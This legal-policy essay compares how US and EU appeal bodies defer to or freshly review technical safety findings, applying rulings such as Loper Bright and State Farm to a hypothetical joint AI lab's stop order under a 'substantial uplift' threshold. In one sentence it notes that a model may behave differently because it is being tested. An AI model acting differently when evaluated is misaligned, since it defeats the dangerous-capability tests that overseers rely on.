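# Deference or Fresh Review: How Appeal Bodies Judge Technical Safety Findings, from US and EU Courts to AI Capability Thresholds

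## What does an appeal body decide when it reviews a safety finding?

Governments give safety authorities the power to halt technologies they judge too dangerous, for example by grounding a type of aircraft, withdrawing a medicine or closing a plant. The party that has to stop can usually appeal to a court, board or panel (the appeal body), which must then decide how far to trust someone else's technical judgment. The rule that governs this is called the standard of review. Under some standards the appeal body shows deference, which means that it upholds a decision it might not have made itself, provided the decision meets a minimum of reasoning and evidence. Under fresh review, or review *de novo*, the appeal body decides the question itself and gives the original decision no special weight.

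The same problem now arises in artificial intelligence. Many AI developers have adopted capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer must stop a model or strengthen its safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that tests AI models, found such thresholds in nine of twelve company policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Companies impose these commitments on themselves. Stop orders, which are binding instructions to halt the training, use or release of a model, are rarer. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven.

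### A stop at a joint lab

Suppose that several states run an AI lab together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a multinational project modelled on Intelsat, the body through which states jointly ran communications satellites. In this example, the lab's charter requires a stop when a model gives novices "substantial uplift" in planning dangerous biological work. The lab's safety authority, the expert body that applies this clause, interprets "substantial uplift" as at least doubling the novices' success.

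The authority runs a trial in which 11 of 20 novices with the model succeed (55%), compared with 4 of 20 novices without it (20%). The first rate is 2.75 times the second, so the authority makes a threshold finding, its formal conclusion that the model has crossed the threshold, and orders a stop. The lab's development side, which wants to keep training the model, appeals.

Something close to the first half of this story has happened. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, that level calls for safeguards during development as well as before release. The company paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet its new security controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing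 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, a hold on its largest planned training run, and great cost and delay to research. Nobody appealed, since the company that made the finding also bore the consequences. In the joint lab, one party makes the finding and another bears the consequences.

### Five questions inside one finding

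"This model gives substantial uplift" sounds like a single fact. The authority had to settle five separate matters before it could assert it, and the development side may attack any of them:

1. What do the charter's words mean?
2. Were the tests sound?
3. What can anyone infer from the results?
4. How much caution should the authority apply when the answer is uncertain?
5. Was the procedure fair, and were the stated reasons the real ones?

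Safety engineers already break claims down in much the same way. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four components of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. A threshold finding argues for the opposite conclusion but needs the same parts. Lawyers also consider the procedure used to reach the finding.

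The charter uses the word "substantial", and the authority supplied the number two. Company policies are no more exact. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons. In the wording that METR collected, OpenAI asks about "meaningful counterfactual assistance" and measures it against the tools available in 2021. The date matters because the new model adds less if the 20 novices without it can use every AI system already on the market than if they have only the tools of 2021. A dispute over which tools the comparison group had is therefore partly about experimental design and partly about what the charter means by uplift.

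Whether the tests were sound is a more clearly technical question. An appellant would ask how the authority recruited the novices and assigned them to groups, what counted as success, and whether the graders knew which plans came from which group. It might also ask how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's full ability, since too little effort understates the danger. There is no settled protocol to check the answers against. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

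A conclusion drawn from a well-run trial can still be weak. The authority generalized from forty volunteers to novices in general, and with groups this small, chance alone can change the ratio considerably. The charter refers to planning, so the authority need not show that anyone could carry out the work. But if it defends the stop by pointing to real attacks, it relies on a further inference that the trial did not test.

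A safety finding also depends on how much certainty it requires. OpenAI acted on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the dangerous level, which is a much lower bar than showing that it had. Buhl and colleagues describe a similar presumption in safety cases, where a system counts as unsafe until its developer argues convincingly otherwise. The joint lab's authority might require proof, a better-than-even chance, or only a possibility it cannot dismiss. Lowering the bar would stop more models that had not crossed the threshold but let through fewer that had. More data would reduce the doubt, but the authority would still have to decide which error it would rather risk.

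Procedure covers whether the development side saw the data and had a chance to answer, and whether the authority stopped the model for the reason it gave. Perez describes a June 2026 case in which procedure was the problem. The US government, citing national security, barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. The company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone until it could restore access in stages. The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. An appeal body could hardly have weighed these objections about inference, baseline and caution without a reasoned finding from the government.

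### From no review to fresh review

Standards of review form a range. The table gives four points on it and applies each to the joint lab.

| Standard | What the appeal body may do | When the stop order would fall |
|---|---|---|
| No review | Dismiss the appeal without looking at the finding | Never |
| Review for irrationality | Strike down a decision that no reasonable authority could have reached | The two groups did equally well and the authority ordered a stop anyway |
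| Review of the reasoning | Check that the authority considered the right factors and tied its conclusion to its evidence | The authority never explained why "substantial" means doubling |
| Fresh review | Answer the question itself | The appeal body looks at the same results and is not persuaded |

The top row is rare in practice. US law exempts actions from review when a statute commits them to an agency's discretion, but the Congressional Research Service (2020), which advises Congress, describes this exception as quite narrow because it applies only where the statute gives a court no meaningful standard to judge by. The term "substantial uplift" is vague, but it does set a standard. A charter that let the authority stop any model "whenever it sees fit" would come much closer to the exception.

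Most of the disputes concern the middle of the range, which includes US hard-look review and the EU courts' test for manifest error. It also has finer gradations, such as review for "clear error". The Ninth Circuit (2022), a US federal appeals court, explains in its guide to standards of review that a judge applying this standard needs a definite and firm conviction that the trial court made a mistake before overturning its finding. If the evidence permits two views, the first decision-maker's choice stands. In the joint lab's case, that rule would probably save the authority's finding. A careful reader could take 11 against 4 as good evidence of a doubling or as a hint to be tested in a larger trial, and the authority's reading would stand because it came first.

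An appeal body can apply different standards to different parts of a finding. According to the Ninth Circuit's guide, the US Supreme Court has instructed courts to break a mixed question of law and fact into its parts where possible and review each part by its own standard. The joint lab's appeal body could therefore interpret the charter afresh and still defer to the authority's grading of the novices' plans.

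Anthropic's policy already divides review this way, though nobody outside the company can reverse a decision made under it. When the policy calls for outside reviewers, they publish their views on the company's reasoning and risk assessment. A separate third-party check, about once a year, covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not the substance of its decisions. A company officer decides how to interpret the policy, and that officer and the chief executive make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

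A veto falls outside the range because its holder does not have to judge the decision against a standard, as an appeal body does. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lets any member of its Executive Council veto the technical body's decisions. This structure allows the technical body to act fast, but a member state can veto a decision simply because it dislikes the result, without first finding an error.

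### The record and the remedy

Two further choices shape an appeal as much as the standard does, and one is which evidence the appeal body may consider. The administrative record consists of the documents and evidence that the authority had before it when it decided. Suppose that after the stop the development side runs its own trial, with 200 novices, and finds hardly any uplift. An appeal body confined to the record cannot consider that trial. The law article *Article III, Agency Adjudication, and the Origins of the Appellate Review Model* describes the model that US courts follow, in which a reviewing court that thinks more evidence is critical sends the case back instead of taking the evidence itself. *Administrative Appeals* (Ridgeway, 2011), a North Carolina judge's guide for fellow judges, describes the alternative, in which the court hears the evidence anew, disregards the agency's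 findings and makes its own.

Whether to admit new evidence is a separate choice from the standard of review. An appeal body can review the old record completely afresh and still consider only the trial of forty novices. Once it admits the trial of 200, it is deciding whether the model is over the threshold today, rather than whether the authority decided correctly on what it knew.

The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Agency Appellate Systems* (2020) gives US agencies official advice on their internal appeals. It suggests that agencies consider avoiding fresh review of facts and of the application of law to facts, and that many of them should limit new evidence on appeal. But its recommendations mainly concern decisions that follow an evidentiary hearing, where the parties have already had a chance to present their case. The joint lab's authority designed the trial, ran it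 and judged the results. If the development side had no part in making the record, the argument for holding it to that record is much weaker.

The other choice is what the appeal body can do when an appeal succeeds. Suppose it decides that the authority failed to justify its comparison group. It could annul the stop order, which cancels it and lets training resume. It could remand the decision, which means sending it back for the authority to make again, perhaps with a better explanation or a better trial. Or it could substitute its own decision, for example by declaring that the uplift is not substantial, or by allowing training to continue but forbidding release. Substitution requires the most technical knowledge, because finding a flaw in the authority's reasoning is easier than correcting it. The rules must also settle whether the stop order stays in force during the appeal. If an appeal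 automatically suspends the order, the development side can finish the training run before the appeal is decided.

The right combination depends on the appeal's purpose. Christopher Walker and Matthew Wiener studied appeals at twelve US agencies. Their *Improving Models for Agency Appellate Review* (The Regulatory Review, 2021) lists seven aims, including correcting errors, keeping decisions consistent, making policy and securing political accountability. A system built to correct errors has more reason to examine facts closely than one built to make policy, which can leave most of them unreviewed. Walker and Wiener were surprised to find that few agencies had fully worked out which aims they were pursuing.

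### Why defer, and why not

The argument for deference is that the authority knows more. Its staff have worked with the model, watched the trial and seen earlier models tested, while members of an appeal body may first encounter the subject in the appellant's brief. LSU Law Center's *Judicial Review*, a set of teaching notes, says that courts see themselves as generalists. The Ninth Circuit considers deferential review appropriate for factual disputes that call on an agency's expertise. In AI, Anthropic wants its outside reviewers to understand how a dangerous-capability test can mislead, for instance when a model behaves differently because it is being tested, and few people have that experience. An appeal body without it may be swayed by the more fluent expert and replace a sound finding with a worse one.

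The argument against deference is that an authority nobody checks may be wrong, captured or self-protective. It may be wrong because it has only forty people or because it chose the wrong comparison. It may be captured, meaning that it serves an outside interest. At a joint lab, a member state whose own companies compete with the lab might welcome a stop, while a state that has staked its budget on the model might press the authority to find nothing. Anthropic guards against similar pressures by refusing reviewers who have a financial stake in the company or close personal ties to its staff. Even without outside pressure, the authority may act to protect itself, because it would be blamed for letting a dangerous model through, whereas few people would miss the research lost by stopping a harmless one. Deferential review would catch crude cases, such as a stop with no evidence behind it, but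 it could miss a bad decision that a capable staff had justified plausibly.

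## What did Loper Bright end, and what deference did it leave?

US law on deference has changed most on the question of what a statute's words mean. At the joint lab, that question is whether "substantial uplift" means at least a doubling. For forty years, US courts often had to accept an agency's reading of a statute if it was reasonable. The U.S. Supreme Court overruled this rule, known as Chevron deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

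Chevron took its name from a 1984 case about air pollution. The Clean Air Act required permits for building or modifying a "stationary source" of pollution, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed states to treat a whole plant as one source. A company could then install a dirtier machine without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere in the plant. The term could also mean each piece of equipment, in which case the new machine would need a permit.

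The Court resolved the case with a two-step test. A judge first used the ordinary tools of interpretation to ask whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, the judge followed Congress's answer, whatever the agency's view. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to uphold the agency's reading as long as it was permissible, even if another reading seemed better. The EPA won at the second step.

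The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) identifies three assumptions behind Chevron deference: that Congress means an agency to fill the gaps it leaves, that agencies understand their statutes better than courts do, and that agencies answer to voters through the president. Over time the Supreme Court added exceptions. Agencies usually had to adopt their readings through public rulemaking or formal adjudication, and courts withheld deference on questions of great economic and political significance. An authority that first announced its doubling rule in a stop order, without either procedure, might not have received deference even under Chevron.

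### The fishing monitors

Loper Bright, the case that ended Chevron, arose from a rule on herring fishing. A federal fisheries law lets regulators require fishing boats to carry observers who collect data for conservation. The law makes owners pay for the observers on three groups of vessels, and Atlantic herring boats are not among them. In 2020 the National Marine Fisheries Service approved a rule that could make herring boat owners pay too, at up to $710 a day. The agency estimated that this could cut an owner's annual returns by as much as 20%.

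The fishing companies argued that Congress had listed the boats that must pay and left theirs out. One appeals court found that the statute was not entirely clear and deferred to the agency. Another started from the principle that regulated businesses normally bear the costs of compliance, and upheld the rule without saying which Chevron step it relied on. The Supreme Court took the cases only to decide whether to keep Chevron, and sent them back without ruling on whether the companies had to pay.

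Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, relied on section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs how courts review federal agencies. Section 706 requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". It sets deferential tests for policy choices, which courts overturn if they are arbitrary or capricious, and for findings of fact from formal proceedings, which courts overturn if they lack substantial evidence. It sets no such test for legal questions, and Roberts concluded that Congress expected judges to use their own judgment on them.

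He also rejected the idea that ambiguity in a statute gives the agency the right to choose its meaning, since Congress may have been careless or may never have considered the problem. Judges look for the best meaning of an ambiguous statute when no agency is involved, and Roberts saw no reason for them to do otherwise when an agency has offered its own reading.

Justice Kagan replied in dissent that section 706 does not prescribe fresh review of legal questions either, although it uses the words *de novo* elsewhere. She argued that a judge who asks whether an agency's reading is reasonable is still deciding a question of law. The majority conceded that the text does not expressly require fresh review but thought that a long judicial tradition made express words unnecessary. Because the text alone does not clearly settle the matter, much of the disagreement was about history and which institution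 is better at resolving ambiguity.

### What an agency can still rely on

An agency's reading can still persuade a court. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), the weight a reading deserves depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how sound its reasoning is and whether it has been consistent. The Supreme Court endorsed this approach in *Loper Bright* and added that an agency's view may be especially informative where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. At the joint lab, a doubling rule that the authority had published before the trial and applied to earlier models would deserve more weight than one it chose after seeing 11 successes against 4. The court could still prefer a different number in either case.

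Congress can also give the choice to the agency outright. Some statutes tell an agency to define a term, and others use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" that leave it room to choose. One example in *Loper Bright* resembles the lab's charter. US law requires notice to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Commission defines that phrase in its regulations. Under such a statute, the agency chooses the definition, and a court decides how far the delegated power extends and whether the agency reasoned properly within it.

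The U.S. Supreme Court enforced that boundary in *Rutherford v. United States* in 2026. Federal courts may shorten a prisoner's sentence for "extraordinary and compelling" reasons, and Congress authorised the Sentencing Commission to describe what qualifies. Prisoners relied on a 2023 Commission policy statement to argue that a disparity created by a change in sentencing law could count. The Court held that it was neither extraordinary nor compelling, because Congress had deliberately given relief to some prisoners and not others. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Bright Surfaces in the Supreme Court's Opinion in Rutherford* quotes the majority's explanation that the Commission may give meaning to the provision, but only consistently with the statute, which courts interpret independently. By the same logic, a lab authority with power to define "substantial uplift" could set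 it at doubling or tripling, but probably could not count an improvement of 1%.

*Loper Bright* also left deferential review of factfinding and policymaking in place. The Congressional Research Service expected that courts might rely more on *Skidmore* or more readily find that a statute delegates a choice to the agency. It expected either change to limit the agencies' losses.

### When is a chain of amino acids a protein?

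All of this assumes that a court can tell a question of law from a question of science or policy. Justice Kagan doubted that it often can. One of her examples was the Food and Drug Administration's regulation of "biological products", a category that includes any "protein". Applying that definition can require deciding whether a polymer of alpha amino acids qualifies, and whether it must have a specific, defined sequence to do so. Kagan wrote that she did not know many judges who would feel confident answering those questions.

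Chemists could agree on every property of such a molecule and still disagree about whether the statute covers it, because Congress did not say which chains it meant. Yet a judge who did not understand the chemistry could easily draw the line in a senseless place. Roberts answered that the parties and the agency can explain the chemistry to the judge, who then interprets the statute as in any other technical case. Kagan thought this missed the difficulty. Under Chevron, judges had always used their interpretive tools first and deferred only when those tools gave no answer. She thought the remaining questions called for expertise, experience with the regulatory scheme or a choice between competing values.

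Another of her examples uses the word "substantial," which also appears in the lab's charter. Congress ordered "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" at the Grand Canyon, where sightseeing aircraft had become a nuisance. Dictionary definitions help little in deciding how much of the park must be quiet, for how many hours a day, and how much noise still counts as quiet, so someone had to make those decisions.

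"Substantial uplift" is difficult in the same way. A judge could infer from the charter's purpose that the uplift must be large enough to matter to real attacks. Whether doubling novices' success at planning would matter that much is a scientific question, and the answer depends on where would-be attackers usually fail. How much added danger the member states should tolerate before they halt an expensive training run is a policy question. The authority's choice of a twofold threshold combines the legal, scientific and policy judgments. If the court treats the threshold as a question of law, it takes over the scientific and policy judgments too, while treating it as a question of science in effect lets the authority decide how far its own power to stop models extends.

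The majority's strongest reply was that judges had never agreed on how unclear a statute must be to count as ambiguous and trigger *Chevron* deference, so one judge would defer where another would not. Kagan answered that courts cope with ambiguity tests in contract law and elsewhere, and predicted that judges would now argue about how much respect *Skidmore* requires. Her prediction seems fair, but the stakes of the two disputes differ because under *Skidmore* a judge who finds the agency unpersuasive is free to reject its reading. Kagan expected courts to play a commanding role in matters including the rules that will constrain AI.

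### A railway in Utah

Less than a year later the Court decided a case about the word "detailed", a term much like "substantial". Seven Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil from the Uinta Basin to the national network. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires a "detailed" statement of a project's environmental effects. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal body that approves railways, produced a statement more than 3,600 pages long. It covered effects such as those on wetlands and air pollution along the route but did not fully analyse the extra drilling and refining that the line would encourage. An appeals court found this inadequate and cancelled the Board's approval.

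In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025), the Supreme Court reversed. All eight participating justices agreed on the result, though three did so on narrower grounds. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion treated the meaning of "detailed" as a question of law for the court, but how much detail a particular statement needs as a matter of fact and agency discretion (Glicksman 2025). On that second question, judges owe the agency "substantial deference" within a broad zone of reasonableness. Drawing on earlier cases, Kavanaugh added that courts should be most deferential when an agency makes predictive or scientific judgments.

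Lawyers disagreed at once about how this affected *Loper Bright*. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) said only that the Court may have clarified the standards for NEPA cases, modified them or announced new ones. The sharpest criticism comes from a Harvard Law Review comment, *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), which argues that under *Chevron* it seldom mattered much whether a judge called a question one of law or discretion, because agencies received some deference on both. *Loper Bright* removed deference on law and left it on discretion, which made the label far more important. Yet the Court spent only a few sentences explaining why the adequacy of a "detailed" statement was mostly a matter of discretion, when it could have decided for itself how much detail the word requires. Without a method for choosing the label, judges can decide how much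 deference each agency receives.

The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, cited in the Harvard comment, has argued instead that *Loper Bright* left much of the old regime in place under different labels. On this view there is no conflict to explain, because the Court said in 2024 that courts would still defer to agencies on facts and policy. NEPA was also an unlikely statute for reviving *Chevron*, because many agencies administer it and so none had ever qualified for *Chevron* deference when interpreting it.

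The cases are consistent as a matter of doctrine, but that does not answer the complaint about predictability. Nobody reading *Loper Bright* could have known whether courts would review the word "detailed" afresh or defer to the agency on it. Parts of the railway opinion also closely resemble Chevron's second step. For instance, even a judge who would have drawn a different line around the effects to be studied should accept the agency's line if it is reasonable and manageable. The Harvard comment proposes that courts classify statutory words over time, so that "detailed" might always call for fresh review and "feasible" for deference. That would help with words courts have already classified, but it would not help with "substantial uplift" until a court had ruled on that term.

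Glicksman, an environmental law professor, raises a different objection, that broad deference now protects the agencies NEPA was meant to discipline. He finds it unremarkable that courts should generally defer to expert agencies, but Congress passed NEPA partly because agencies with a mission to build things tended to neglect environmental harm, and early courts enforced it strictly for that reason. The same problem could arise at the joint lab. If member states pressed the authority to clear a dangerous model, and the charter allowed someone to challenge that decision, a deferential court would uphold the clearance as readily as a decision to stop.

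### Applying a standard to agreed facts

Sometimes the parties agree on what happened and on the legal standard but disagree about whether the facts meet it. Lawyers call this a mixed question of law and fact. In the 1940s the Supreme Court deferred to agencies on several such questions, including whether newsboys were "employees" under labour law. In *Loper Bright*, Roberts described these rulings as limited to decisions closely tied to the facts, and noted that the Court had not followed them consistently. Kagan saw no real distinction between applying a legal term and interpreting it, because an agency that decides whether "employee" covers newsboys is helping to decide what "employee" means.

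In *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (March 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously resolved one mixed question of law and fact. Douglas Urias-Orellana had fled El Salvador with his family after a hitman shot two of his half-brothers and vowed to kill all his relatives. An immigration judge believed his account but held that it did not amount to "persecution", which US law requires for asylum. The Court ruled that, even though nobody disputed the facts, courts must uphold this conclusion unless any reasonable decision-maker would have been compelled to reach the opposite one.

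The ruling rests on the wording and history of the immigration statute, so it does not establish the same deference for every agency. The Regulatory Review's *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted* (2026) reports that the justices dismissed the argument from *Loper Bright* in a footnote. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Supreme Court Declines To Address Lurking Loper Bright Question* concludes that they did not decide how *Loper Bright* affects mixed questions in general. The family also had not challenged the immigration judge's test, under which death threats count only if they cause significant actual suffering or harm. The government agreed that courts would have reviewed a purely legal challenge to that test afresh.

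### Sorting the joint lab's finding

Suppose the joint lab's charter required its appeal body to follow section 706 as US courts now read it. The appeal body would decide for itself what "substantial uplift" means, including whether "uplift" means improvement over the tools of 2021 or over today's. It would give the authority's doubling rule as much weight as the authority's reasoning justified. But it would defer to the authority's choices about how to recruit the novices and grade their plans, and to its inferences from forty volunteers about novices in general.

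How the appeal body reviews the required level of certainty would depend on whether the charter sets one. If it does, the appeal body would interpret that wording afresh. If the charter leaves the level open, choosing one looks like policymaking, and the appeal body would ask only whether the choice was reasonable. It would decide afresh which procedures the charter requires.

This division gives the authority an incentive to leave its legal standard unstated. By writing that "substantial" means at least a doubling, it states a standard that the appeal body can replace. Had it written only that 11 of 20 against 4 of 20 was substantial in the circumstances, it could claim to have applied the charter to the facts, much as the immigration judge did. That would be risky, because a conclusion without reasons earns little weight under *Skidmore* and may fail for lack of explanation. The drafters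 could remove the incentive by requiring the authority to define "substantial" numerically, by rule, before it tests a model.

Drafters of AI rules have already faced this choice, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares several of their answers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, covered models that pose serious risks, for example by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical or biological weapons. It told the Department of Commerce to define and regularly update the technical conditions that would trigger reporting duties. Until Commerce defined them, the duties would generally apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 gave its regulator less discretion. From 2027 the regulator could have changed the bill's computing threshold,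 but not its threshold of $100 million in training costs, which was fixed in the text.

A figure such as 10²⁶ leaves a court little to interpret. But computing power is only a proxy for ability, and as algorithms improve, developers can build equally capable models with less of it. A phrase about lowering barriers does not go out of date in this way, but it invites a dispute over meaning, which a US court would now settle itself unless the legislature had given that task to an agency. The paper suggests that Congress can combine the two by setting a broad definition in the statute and letting an agency write and update a more technical one. The joint lab's drafters would have similar options:

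| Charter wording | What the appeal body would decide afresh | Where it would defer to the authority |
|---|---|---|
| "substantial uplift" | What counts as substantial, after considering the authority's view | Test design, results and predictions |
| "substantial uplift, as defined in the authority's rules" | Whether the definition stays within the limits of "substantial uplift" | The choice of doubling over, say, tripling, as well as the tests |
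| "substantial uplift, as determined by the authority" | How far the delegated power extends | The measure of uplift and its application to each model |
| "at least double the success rate in the trial set out in the annex" | What the annex requires | How the authority ran the trial and read the results |

The phrase "as determined by the authority" would probably protect the stop order best. It resembles the wording of a US water pollution law, cited in *Loper Bright*, that depends on "the judgment of" the EPA's head. It would let the authority respond to a danger that no rule had anticipated, but also require a doubling for one model and a 50% improvement for the next. The developers' main protection would then be the authority's duty to explain the change. Requiring the authority to set a definition by rule would give developers a number to plan around before they spend money on training.

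## What does hard-look review ask of a technical judgment?

Even where US courts defer to an agency on facts and policy, the agency must explain its decision to them. The Supreme Court gave its leading account of section 706's "arbitrary or capricious" test in a dispute over seatbelts. Lawyers call the test hard-look review because judges check whether the agency took a hard look at the problem.

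### Seatbelts and airbags

In 1977 the US Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit "passive restraints", which protect occupants without any action on their part. Carmakers could choose between airbags and automatic seatbelts. The department's safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and it expected 60% of new cars to have airbags. By 1981, however, carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and owners could unhook most of those belts and leave them unhooked. NHTSA decided it could no longer predict a significant benefit from a requirement that would cost about $1 billion. It rescinded the rule, and insurers sued.

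Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, listed four grounds on which a court would normally find a decision arbitrary:

1. The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
2. It completely overlooked an important aspect of the problem.
3. Its explanation contradicts the evidence it had.
4. Its decision is so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion could account for it.

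All nine justices ruled against NHTSA on airbags because it had overlooked an important aspect of the problem. The trouble with detachable belts justified rejecting only those belts. NHTSA still considered airbags effective, and the existing rule already allowed them, yet the agency had not written one sentence about requiring airbags alone. White added that agencies need not discuss every conceivable alternative, but this one was part of the rule that NHTSA was cancelling.

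The justices split five to four over the detachable belts, where the dispute was over a technical inference. NHTSA had surveys of drivers whose cars came with automatic belts. In Volkswagen Rabbits, 34% of drivers with manual belts wore them, compared with 84% of those with automatic belts. NHTSA discounted the surveys because the buyers were unusual and because the cars had a device that kept the engine from starting until the driver fastened the belt. General Motors had dropped that device from its 1980 Chevettes, and 70% of their drivers still wore the automatic belts. Even so, the majority let NHTSA decide how far the surveys applied to the whole country. White called this precisely the type of issue on which courts should be most hesitant to intrude.

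He did object that NHTSA had ignored inertia. A driver has to fasten a manual belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt, once reconnected, keeps working until someone unhooks it. Between 20% and 50% of motorists wore belts some of the time, and automatic belts seemed likely to protect these people more often. NHTSA was free to conclude otherwise, but it had to address the point. It also could not simply cite "substantial uncertainty" but had to explain the evidence it had and, as a rule, why it was acting before looking for more. Justice Rehnquist and three colleagues found NHTSA's explanation about automatic belts adequate, though "by no means a model". They also thought a new administration could reasonably weigh the costs and benefits differently.

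The carmakers had argued that judges should review an agency less strictly when it removes a safety rule. White held that the same test applies to removing a rule as to issuing one. By that reasoning, the joint lab's authority would have to explain a decision to lift a stop order as well as it explains a decision to issue one.

### Reasons given at the time

Lawyers defending NHTSA told the Court why an airbag requirement might have been a mistake, citing small cars and hostile public opinion. White refused to consider these reasons because NHTSA had not given them when it made its decision.

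This rule comes from the Supreme Court's two decisions in *SEC v. Chenery*. The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a utility company's managers benefit from shares they bought during its reorganisation. In 1943 the Court rejected the order because the Commission had relied on judge-made rules that did not support it. The Commission then reached the same result for reasons drawn from its own experience, and the Court upheld that order in 1947. A remand may therefore produce only a better explanation of the same decision. But if judges supplied the missing reasons, they would be making the technical choice that Congress gave to the agency. Courts will still uphold an imperfectly written decision if they can follow the agency's reasoning.

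Courts review findings of fact under a related test called "substantial evidence". A finding passes if a reasonable person could accept the evidence in the whole record as enough to support it. The test is less demanding than its name suggests, since the supporting evidence need not outweigh the evidence on the other side. It overlaps with the third of White's grounds, because a finding without adequate evidence is also arbitrary. But an agency can have enough evidence and still fail to explain its reasoning. At the joint lab, 11 successes against 4 might well be substantial evidence of uplift, and a court could still reject the stop order because the authority never justified its comparison group.

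### Nuclear waste and a figure of zero

Less than three weeks before *State Farm*, the justices decided *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to consider the environmental effects of a power plant's waste when it licensed the plant. It told its licensing boards to assume that the longest-lived waste, once sealed in an underground salt repository, would release nothing. Nobody had yet chosen a site for the repository, and the Commission admitted that water might get in and carry radioactive material out. An appeals court struck down the assumption because it kept the boards from ever counting this uncertainty against a plant.

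The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice O'Connor gave three reasons:

- The Commission had adopted the figure for a limited purpose, and was studying how and where to store the waste in separate proceedings.
- The zero was one entry in a table that overstated harm elsewhere, for instance by assuming that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before anyone sealed the repository.
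- The Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

The third reason became the best known, and Justice Kavanaugh relied on it in the Utah railway case. But the Commission had done substantial work before the Court deferred to it. Its staff estimated that a meteor big enough to damage the repository would hit a given square kilometre once in 50 trillion years. They also modelled where contaminated water would flow. The Commission then summarised the uncertainties in public and explained why they should not change the outcome for any single plant. The Environmental Law Reporter (1983) noted that case law already required agencies to disclose uncertainties in their environmental statements. O'Connor confirmed that the Commission had done so before she deferred. By then, no party seriously disputed that zero release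 was the more likely outcome, so the Court did not have to decide how weak a prediction could be and still receive deference.

The two rulings are fairly consistent. The Commission had identified the strongest fact against its conclusion and explained why it discounted that fact, while NHTSA had said nothing about airbags or inertia. White was as deferential as O'Connor on the one contested inference that NHTSA did explain, which concerned the reach of the driver surveys. Courts thus accept a wider range of conclusions when the science is difficult, but the agency must still address an obvious problem. The line is not always clear, because a judge can often describe the same weakness either as a missing step or as a matter of scientific judgment. Rehnquist's group, for example, accepted an explanation that White found incomplete.

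### Unanswered comments and changed positions

An agency can lose because it failed to answer a single objection. The Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) concerned a plan to reduce ozone pollution that drifts across state borders. The EPA designed the plan for 23 states and chose pollution controls by looking for the point at which further spending would bring little additional improvement. Commenters warned that if some states dropped out, the EPA would have to redo this analysis. The agency responded by adding a clause that kept the plan in force for whichever states remained. Litigation then removed 12 states, which accounted for over 70% of the emissions the EPA had planned to address.

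The Court voted five to four to suspend enforcement of the plan against the challengers. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the new clause showed the EPA was aware of the objection, but "awareness is not itself an explanation". The EPA had not explained why controls chosen for 23 states would still be cost-effective for fewer. It published a fuller justification after the hearing, but the Clean Air Act barred the justices from considering it.

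Justice Barrett argued in dissent that the missing explanation might not have mattered. She thought the EPA had set its limits from nationwide industry data, so the number of states made no difference (Hickman, Pierce and Walker, *Federal Administrative Law Cases and Materials*, 2025). The majority answered that the government had not made this argument. Barrett also objected that the Court had acted in a highly technical case without fully engaging with the record (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Blocks EPA ‘Good Neighbor’ Ozone Emission Rule*). The law professor Steve Vladeck, in *How Ohio v. EPA Reshapes Equitable Relief*, called the majority's view of the courts' role "remarkably aggressive". The criticism has some force, because every technical plan depends on assumptions that an opponent can question, and the majority suspended this one without finding that a proper answer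 would have changed it.

The justices were more forgiving in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025). Manufacturers need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell new e-cigarettes, and the agency had told them it would not require any specific type of study. It then rejected flavoured products whose makers had not supplied a randomised trial, a study that followed the same users over a long period, or other evidence it considered equally reliable. The manufacturers argued that the FDA had changed its requirements after they applied.

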